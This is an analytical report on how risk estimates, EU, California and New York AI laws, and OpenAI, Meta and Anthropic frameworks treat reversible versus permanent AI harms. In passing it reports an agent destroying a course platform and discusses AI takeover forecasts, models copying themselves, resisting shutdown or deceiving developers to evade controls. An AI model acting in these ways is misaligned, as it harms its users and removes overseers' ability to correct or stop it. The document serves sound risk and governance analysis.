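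Whether a loss is permanent therefore matters less if we expect more risk in the long run. A 20% risk per century is about 0.22% a year. At that discount rate, a permanent loss is ten times as bad as one that heals at 2% a year. If the risk is 0.1% per century, a permanent loss is about 2,000 times as bad.

A pessimist can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the danger is temporary. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% in each century after that, the expected future is worth about 640 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%. Thorstad doubts the risk will fall so far. Tarsney notes that settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but less so against engineered pathogens or superintelligent AI.

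### When a lock-in leads to extinction

Tarsney suggests that changes to institutions or values are easier to undo than extinction, so their effects should fade faster. A reader in the forum discussion *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)* took this as a reason to give slightly lower priority to existential risks other than extinction.

For REGIME, that reasoning leaves out most of the loss. Counting only the 80 or so years lived under the regime gives a loss of 0.008% of a million-year future, but including the chance of extinction before an overthrow raises it to 20%. Tarsney assumes that later disasters are equally likely whichever grant people choose, which is reasonable when comparing two grants of $1 million but not when a lock-in makes extinction more likely. An assessor therefore has to consider what else could go wrong during a failure before treating it as temporary.

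### What a cut-off leaves out

Suppose that over the next century there is a 1% chance of REGIME, which removes 20% of future value, and a separate 0.1% chance of EXTINCTION, which removes all of it. The expected losses are

- REGIME: 1% × 20% = 0.2% of future value
- EXTINCTION: 0.1% × 100% = 0.1% of future value

An assessor who counts only existential catastrophes, by either of Greaves's thresholds, reports 0.1% and omits two thirds of the expected loss. The omission also distorts priorities. A treaty that halved the chance of REGIME would save as much expected value as a programme that eliminated the chance of EXTINCTION, but the assessor would record no benefit from the treaty.

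Smaller losses can matter too if they are likely enough. LEAK removes only 0.5% of future value, but a 30% chance of it would add an expected loss of 0.15%, which is more than EXTINCTION adds.

A cut-off can also exaggerate the total if the assessor treats every failure above it as a complete loss. If the yearly chance of overthrowing the regime were slightly below 0.25%, REGIME would remove just over half of future value and pass the 50% threshold. This tiny change in one input would raise the reported total from 0.1% to 1.1%, because the assessor would add REGIME's full 1% probability to the 0.1% for EXTINCTION. The expected loss would be about 0.6%.

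A cut-off distorts the estimate of expected harm less if the assessor uses it only to decide which failures to study first. A rough estimate of the losses from failures below the cut-off would show whether those losses are small enough to ignore.

### Recoveries that lower the odds

Even if civilization fully recovers from a disaster, the disaster can reduce the value of the future by making the next one more likely or harder to survive. Arepo has published several models of this, all of which define success as spreading to other stars. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* assigns probabilities to moves between states such as preindustrial, industrial and a "time of perils", in which people can destroy their civilization but don't yet have self-sustaining settlements elsewhere. A collapse sends people back to an earlier state. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*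 (Arepo, 2023) separates the present time of perils from later ones, because a rebuilt civilization would have ruins to learn from but almost no fossil fuels.

Even a minor setback reduces long-term value in these models, because it prolongs the dangerous period. Arepo gives the example of a depression that delays progress by ten years. If the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year, the delay adds about 2% to the chance of a collapse before people settle other planets. If a collapse would cut the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression removes about 0.4% of long-term value.

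If PANDEMIC caused a similar delay, it would also lose 0.4% instead of almost nothing. A 1% chance of PANDEMIC would then be about 4% as bad as a 0.1% chance of EXTINCTION. The gap is still large, but much smaller than the 20,000-fold difference in lost output.

A later essay, Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, reduces the model to one formula. The probability of getting through the time of perils without a collapse is

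p = (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

where n is the number of years it takes. Each civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, so the next one takes longer. Arepo multiplies n by a "friction" factor after every collapse. In the most optimistic case, the whole period takes 120 years, of which 80 have already passed since 1945.

The next table uses this formula to compare the present civilization's chance of getting through with its first successor's chance. Each figure is the proportion by which a collapse would reduce the present chance.

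| Friction | Yearly risk 0.1% | Yearly risk 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 12% | 32% |
| 4 | 36% | 73% |
| 16 | 85% | 99.6% |

Arepo measures these losses in "units of extinction", where one unit is the loss from extinction today. With a friction of 16, a yearly risk of 0.1% and rounded probabilities, *Fruit picking as an existential risk* puts the loss from a collapse at about 0.84 units. Arepo concludes that people who care about the long term should work on preventing recoverable catastrophes almost as urgently as on preventing extinction.

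One commenter objected that this conclusion depends on the numbers, and doubted that the two kinds of catastrophe matter equally. The inputs are weak. Arepo got the 120 years by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long it would take to build a colony on Mars, and admits that friction is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. In the table, the loss at a yearly risk of 0.1% ranges from 12% to 85% depending on friction alone.

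There are plausible reasons for high and low values. Arepo expects fossil fuels to be lost, metals to corrode within centuries, and phosphorus to end up scattered across the sea. Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that rebuilding might be at least as easy as the first time, because people have left so much refined material behind. Arepo replies that this supply would shrink with every collapse and every century between collapses.

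The calculation also counts only the first successor, but a third civilization could try if that one collapsed too. If survivors always rebuilt, however many collapses occurred, then with a friction of 1.4 and a yearly risk of 0.1%, one collapse would remove less than 0.1% of the chance of eventual success, not 12%. With a friction of 16, the loss would still be about 85%, because the third civilization would have practically no chance. At low friction, the loss depends mainly on whether survivors rebuild at all. A 10% chance of permanent failure after each collapse would raise it to about 11%.

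Arepo accepts that the essay's comparison is irrelevant to anyone who expects human-level AI within about a decade and thinks it will cause extinction if it goes wrong and solve every other problem if it goes well. The comparison matters more if AI might cause a collapse without extinction, or if a world with safe AI would still have nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. The earlier models also barely cover lasting totalitarian governments, so they don't suit REGIME well.

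The models are more useful for finding out which inputs matter than for producing a final answer. Arepo's *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* gives the example of someone who finds that a nuclear war would cut humanity's chance of reaching the stars by 51%, and who is twice as likely to succeed in preventing one as in preventing extinction through an AI takeover. That person should work on preventing nuclear war, but the margin is only 2%. If the true reduction were 49%, they should work on preventing extinction through an AI takeover instead.

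### Forecasts that define the harm differently

Estimates of expected harm can take their probabilities from published forecasts, but these often describe different events. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% probability of disaster this century. Thorstad reports this as the chance of "civilizational collapse", while Tarsney reports it as the chance that humanity will not survive. If a collapse had an 80% chance of full recovery and otherwise ended in extinction, the expected loss of future value would be 10% on Thorstad's reading and 50% on Tarsney's.

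In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Paul Christiano estimated a 22% probability of an AI takeover and a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI. He estimated a 46% probability that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within those same ten years. Because one person gave all three estimates on the same day, the gaps between them are entirely due to definitions.

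The 46% consists of 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia. The takeover figure alone leaves out more than half of what Christiano considered irreversible. But the 9% might not count as irreversible, because survivors of a war that killed most people could rebuild. If they had an 80% chance of a full recovery, the total would fall to about 39%. Christiano also warned that his numbers were very imprecise and changed from day to day.

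Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI separates costly failures from permanent ones. Multiplying his original estimates gives a probability of about 13.5% that, by 2070, AI systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. He gave a 40% chance that this would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, which lowers the probability to 5.4%. He also gave a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which lowers it to about 5%.

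Carlsmith estimates that people would fail to contain or correct the damage 40% of the time. An assessor who counted every trillion-dollar failure as permanent would therefore get a probability of disempowerment 2.5 times as high. OUTAGE costs $6.6 trillion, so it would meet the damage condition if the agents were seeking power, even though the world recovers within a year.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs et al., 2023) reports the median probabilities that two groups in a forecasting tournament gave for AI causing a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. The groups were AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. A catastrophe meant the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The estimates can therefore be compared between groups as well as between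 definitions.

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate for catastrophe is four times their estimate for extinction, and the superforecasters' is between five and six times theirs. When both groups estimate the same outcome, the experts' figure is between five and eight times the superforecasters'. Comparing the experts' figure for catastrophe with the superforecasters' figure for extinction therefore gives a gap of more than thirtyfold. The different definitions explain a large part of that gap, though a reader could easily mistake all of it for disagreement about AI.

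Neither question in the tournament is about recovery. PANDEMIC, in which almost no future value is lost, is right at the threshold for a catastrophe. REGIME meets neither definition unless the regime kills an enormous number of people. A forecaster could therefore be very worried about a permanent police state and still give low estimates for both questions.

Surveys of AI researchers more often mention permanence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Other respondents saw a version that named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and their median was 10%.

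Definitions can't explain that difference, because any extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances. A consistent person would therefore answer the second question with the same probability or a lower one. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. A twofold difference between surveys is thus weak evidence of real disagreement, even when the questions look almost identical.

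Thorstad reports that participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 19% probability of human extinction by 2100. Toby Ord's 2020 estimate for existential catastrophe over roughly the same period was one in six, or about 17%. Ord's definition is broader, which by itself should have made his figure higher, so the participants must have been more pessimistic than he was about extinction. According to Tarsney, there were only 19 participants, so they may not represent anyone else.

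Some surveys don't separate permanent harm from temporary harm. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Respondents could agree with that statement whether they expected extinction or only failures like OUTAGE.

To estimate expected harm from these figures, an assessor has to multiply each probability by the share of future value that the event would remove. The survey's 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment implies an expected loss of 5% if both outcomes destroy all future value. If half of that probability is for a disempowerment that leaves people with 40% of the value, the expected loss is 4%. The adjustment is small here because the survey question is already limited to permanent and severe outcomes. For a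 question about catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, it could reduce the expected loss almost to zero.

### Counting the same harm twice

Reporting several measures side by side is safe, but adding them together can count one harm more than once. Suppose an AI agent destroys a data centre whose future profits had a present value of $10 billion, and a replacement costs $8 billion. If the owner rebuilds immediately, the loss is $8 billion plus any profits missed during construction. If the owner never rebuilds, the loss is $10 billion. Adding the two figures to get $18 billion would be wrong, because the owner can't both replace the data centre and lose all its future profits.

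For a whole economy, whether to add repair costs to lost output depends on whether the output figures include repair work. The $6.6 trillion cost of OUTAGE is $5.6 trillion of lost output plus $1 trillion of repairs. National accounts count repair work as output, so in a year of heavy repairs, total output overstates what is left for everything else. Adding the $1 trillion corrects for that. If the assessor had already excluded repair work from output, the $5.6 trillion would include the diverted resources, and adding the repairs would count them twice.

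In PANDEMIC, the $555 trillion cost is entirely lost output, so an assessor who measured future value by output and then added the recovery cost would count it twice. Adding a monetary value for the 800 million deaths would also double-count part of the loss. Lost output includes what the dead would have produced and spent on themselves, and the value of a person's life to that person already includes their enjoyment of what they would have bought. An assessor who wants a single total should subtract that spending first, which isn't necessary if the deaths are listed separately.

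An estimate of expected value already includes the value of keeping options open if it assumes that people will learn more and then choose the better option. Adding that value separately would then count it twice.

An assessor can make the opposite mistake by discounting for the same risk twice. Suppose the only reason to discount is a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. The expected loss from a permanent 10% fall in output is then 100 years' output. If the assessor first reduces each future year's expected output to allow for extinction and then also applies the 0.1% discount rate, the estimate drops to 50 years' output.

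## How laws and company safety frameworks treat reversibility

Legislators and AI companies usually describe a kind of event or risk and attach a duty to it, such as reporting an incident or securing a model. They seldom estimate expected harm. The European Union's rules refer to reversibility several times but set no threshold for how long or costly a recovery has to be. California and New York set thresholds in deaths and dollars but don't include reversibility.

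### Serious incidents in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers, must report serious incidents to national authorities. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers deaths and serious harm to health, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also covers "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", the only harm on the list that must be irreversible.

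Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a disruption can be irreversible even if engineers could eventually repair the damage, as they nearly always can. Assessors should consider whether people have to rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that isn't readily available, and whether essential records, such as patient data, are beyond reliable reconstruction. A disabled substation counts if nobody can repair or replace it "without years-long lead times". These are mostly tests of recovery time. The draft also lists contamination of water, soil or air but gives no minimum duration, so a spill that clears within a day might count. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*).

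Under the draft's tests, whether OUTAGE counts as reversible depends on how the agents disabled the power grid. If they burned out large transformers, the disruption would probably be irreversible. If engineers only had to clean and restart the control computers, it would be reversible, even though world output fell by 10%.

Whether a disruption is judged reversible mainly affects how soon a company must report it. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a company has two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. A reversible outage would still be reportable if it killed people or seriously damaged property, but the company would have longer to report it. Giving irreversible disruptions the shortest deadline makes more sense as a way to warn other operators of the same AI system than as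 a way to help with repairs, because early help is most useful while people can still limit the damage.

PocketOS needed about two days to find out that its data had survived, so a hospital in the same position could reach the deadline without knowing whether it had permanently lost its patient records. The Commission's draft instructs companies to send an initial report if they can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible, and the Act lets them complete it later.

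The draft does give one number related to repair, for property. To judge whether damage is serious, assessors should consider whether the owner can restore the property to its former state, and the damage, repair cost or loss of value should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a $10 million machine, that is $500,000. This threshold does not show whether the damage is permanent.

### Which systems count as high-risk

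Reversibility also appears in the AI Act's rules for adding new uses to its list of high-risk systems. The Commission can add a use if its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as the risk from systems already listed. *Article 7*, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists 11 criteria for that judgement. One is the extent to which an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available.

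However, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights can never count as easily reversible. The criterion therefore has almost no effect, because the Commission can only add uses that pose a risk of those same harms. If a credit system discriminates against an applicant and the bank corrects the decision a week later, the law treats that outcome as not easily reversible, just as it does a fatal misdiagnosis. The rule prevents companies from arguing that an appeals process makes a dangerous system safe, but it also prevents the Commission from using reversibility to rank one harm to health or rights above another.

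Legislators have not changed either provision since passing the Act, but they have postponed the duties that depend on them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amendments in force since 27 July 2026 delay the obligations for high-risk systems. Article 7 now applies from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

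### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers of these models can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety rules are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code classifies a risk as difficult or impossible to reverse if it creates permanent changes or "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate".

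This wording covers both the time and the effort or money that recovery takes, and a failure needs to be extreme in only one respect. PANDEMIC qualifies because recovery takes so long, LEAK because nobody can ever recall the copies, and REGIME because overthrowing a world government takes so much effort. OUTAGE is harder to classify because its repairs cost an extraordinary $1 trillion, but the damage may not count as persistent if people repair it within a year. The wording sets no numerical threshold, so two careful assessors could reach opposite verdicts.

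The verdict has limited legal effect. Developers have to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the code lists irreversibility only as a contributing characteristic of these risks. The essential characteristics are that the risk comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A risk can therefore be systemic even if its effects are easy to reverse, and irreversibility alone doesn't make a risk systemic.

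The code's definition of "resolved" also allows for permanent harm. A developer has resolved a serious incident once it has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks. A developer could therefore resolve LEAK while thousands of strangers still had the model. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of resolution. After an irreversible incident, the developer would stop reporting to the authorities long before the danger had passed.

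### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the wording of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two results:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
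- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it

The harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

This definition does not consider whether the damage can be repaired. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would qualify even if the owners repaired everything within a week. Because the damage must come from a single incident, the definition also excludes damage that accumulates across separate incidents. A thousand unconnected frauds of $10 million each would cost $10 billion in total, but none would come near the threshold.

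New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The text from the New York State Senate has the same thresholds as California's law. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an earlier bill that set the human threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators changed that number while bringing the Act closer to California's law, so they probably chose the new one more to match California's rules than because of any finding about how much harm a society can recover from.

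California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. New York requires a report within 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or has good reason to believe it has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California also requires developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

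From 2027, a California state department must recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers. Its remit doesn't include the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition doesn't adjust the $1 billion for inflation, so its real value will fall as prices rise.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) includes a test of reversibility. OpenAI uses the framework to decide which dangerous capabilities to track most closely. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities,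 cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

A harm counts as instantaneous or irremediable if people feel it immediately, or if it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". Either condition is enough, so an immediate harm such as OUTAGE qualifies even if people can repair it completely. The test excludes severe harms that build up slowly and could feasibly be remedied. For example, if AI caused job losses over a decade and governments could offset them with retraining and income support, the losses would not qualify even if they cost $500 billion.

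A company deciding where to concentrate its safety work can reasonably exclude such harms, because slow, reparable harms leave time for other people to act. But a feasible remedy does no good if nobody uses it. The test's result can also depend on how an assessor describes the outcome. In gradual disempowerment, each year's handover of tasks to AI is easy to reverse and would fail the test, but the end state, in which nobody knows how to do the work any more, might pass.

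OpenAI has used the criterion at least once, when it separated self-improvement from a broader category called model autonomy. It did so partly because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be irremediable. It gave less priority to a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, which it placed among the capabilities that need more research.

The requirement that a risk be new also sets a baseline. OpenAI compares what people could do with a model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021, without advanced AI. SB 53 exempts information that is already public in much the same form, but only if the source is something other than a general-purpose AI model. Under both rules, developers can't excuse a danger by pointing out that another AI has already created it.

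OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident. The dollar threshold is hundreds of times lower than in the Preparedness Framework, and the definition has no condition about remedies. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the older framework doesn't track. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own approach.

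The company therefore has a low threshold that does not depend on reversibility and a high one that partly does. An incident that killed 60 people would meet the low threshold but fall far short of the high one.

### Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI credits Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* as one influence on its criteria. Meta's framework also requires an outcome to be instantaneous or irremediable, and describes catastrophic outcomes as large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. Unlike OpenAI, Meta gives no number of deaths or dollars. The lack of a number leaves room to count a loss such as REGIME as catastrophic, but makes it hard for an outsider to show that Meta has misjudged a case.

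Anthropic addresses reversibility in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how Claude, its AI model, should behave and why. Anthropic writes that people don't have to get everything right in the transition to powerful AI, but must avoid mistakes they can't recover from. When a request could cause harm, Claude should weigh how reversible the harm would be, along with its severity, its likelihood and the number of people affected. When someone seeks power, Claude should consider whether they might entrench themselves almost permanently. Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if no one would die.

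Claude has to make these judgements itself, often in the middle of a task and without a numerical threshold. The constitution advises particular caution just before a destructive action, when stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay. Written guidance does not guarantee that a model will recognise an irreversible action. About five weeks after Anthropic published the document, Claude Code reached such a point and went on to destroy Alexey Grigorev's course platform.

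### What the thresholds miss in LEAK and REGIME

SB 53 covers LEAK better before it happens than afterwards. It requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased models against theft and how they assess catastrophic risks. LEAK adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 800 million people, which is 800,000 expected deaths a year. The only doubt is whether a regulator would consider a 0.1% yearly chance "material".

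If thieves take the model, however, the developer may not have to report it. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and New York's law has the same condition. LEAK causes no injuries on the first day and has an even chance of causing none for about 690 years. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to one wouldn't change this, because this part of the law already requires only one injury.

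The outcome could be different if the model escaped on its own. California also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. Whether the state learns that a model's file is on strangers' computers could therefore depend on whether a person or the model itself put it there.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models handle the theft of model weights better. Developers must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, according to act legal and BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and act legal lists the theft of weights among these breaches. Early notice can't bring the copies back, but it would give governments time to prepare for an outbreak. If the developer had published the weights deliberately, there would be no breach to report, and the only safeguard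 would be its risk assessment before release.

In REGIME, SB 53 fails for reasons beyond its thresholds for deaths and property damage. The police state leaves property intact, and if it killed people a few at a time, each incident might stay below 50 deaths. But even a massacre might not qualify, because the dictator who commands the police AI is overseeing it, the AI hasn't evaded its user's control, and nobody has needed its help to build a weapon. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the US federal government, so the regime's conduct could be exempt if it had come to power through that government and rewritten the laws.

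The EU's code gives developers more reason to consider REGIME. Concentration of power and risks to democratic processes are among the examples that developers should draw on when listing possible systemic risks, and the code's description of irreversible changes fits REGIME. But concentration of power isn't one of the four risks that the code specifies for every developer: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore consider REGIME and decide that its model doesn't pose such a systemic risk.

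### The case for counting deaths and dollars

People who disagree about the future can still agree on whether an event has crossed a threshold set in deaths or dollars, because coroners can count the dead and insurers can estimate the damage. Judging whether a loss is permanent requires a forecast, and in the three database deletions the owners at first forecast wrongly. Regulators would find it hard to penalise a company for failing to report an irreversible incident if experts still disagreed about whether it was irreversible.

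A count of deaths is also harder to manipulate than a judgment about reversibility. After an accident, a developer would like to believe the damage is reversible, and it usually knows more about the system than anyone who might contradict it, but it would have much more trouble hiding 60 deaths.

Low thresholds also cover many irreversible failures indirectly, because a catastrophe that destroys most of the future's value will often kill more than 50 people. EXTINCTION and PANDEMIC easily exceed that threshold. The drawback is that the same rules apply to many failures that people could repair, but an unnecessary report does little harm. A rule that stopped a company from developing a model would need a stricter test, since a mistake would do far more harm.

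These advantages are smaller for rules that apply before any harm occurs. A developer assessing catastrophic risk under SB 53 has to forecast deaths rather than count them, and such forecasts are uncertain. An objective threshold also doesn't ensure that anyone checks compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

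Checkable rules can also cover some irreversible failures. Whether someone has copied a model's weights is a question of fact, though investigators may need time to answer it. The EU's five-day rule relies on that fact instead of a forecast of whether anyone will ever recall the copies. Similarly, an official can ask a manufacturer how long a replacement transformer would take to arrive, which is easier than deciding in the abstract whether a blackout is irreversible. Rules like these will miss failures that nobody foresaw when writing them, and they are harder to write for REGIME. Cancelled elections and closed newspapers are easy to observe, but by the time they happen, the officials who receive the reports may work for the regime.
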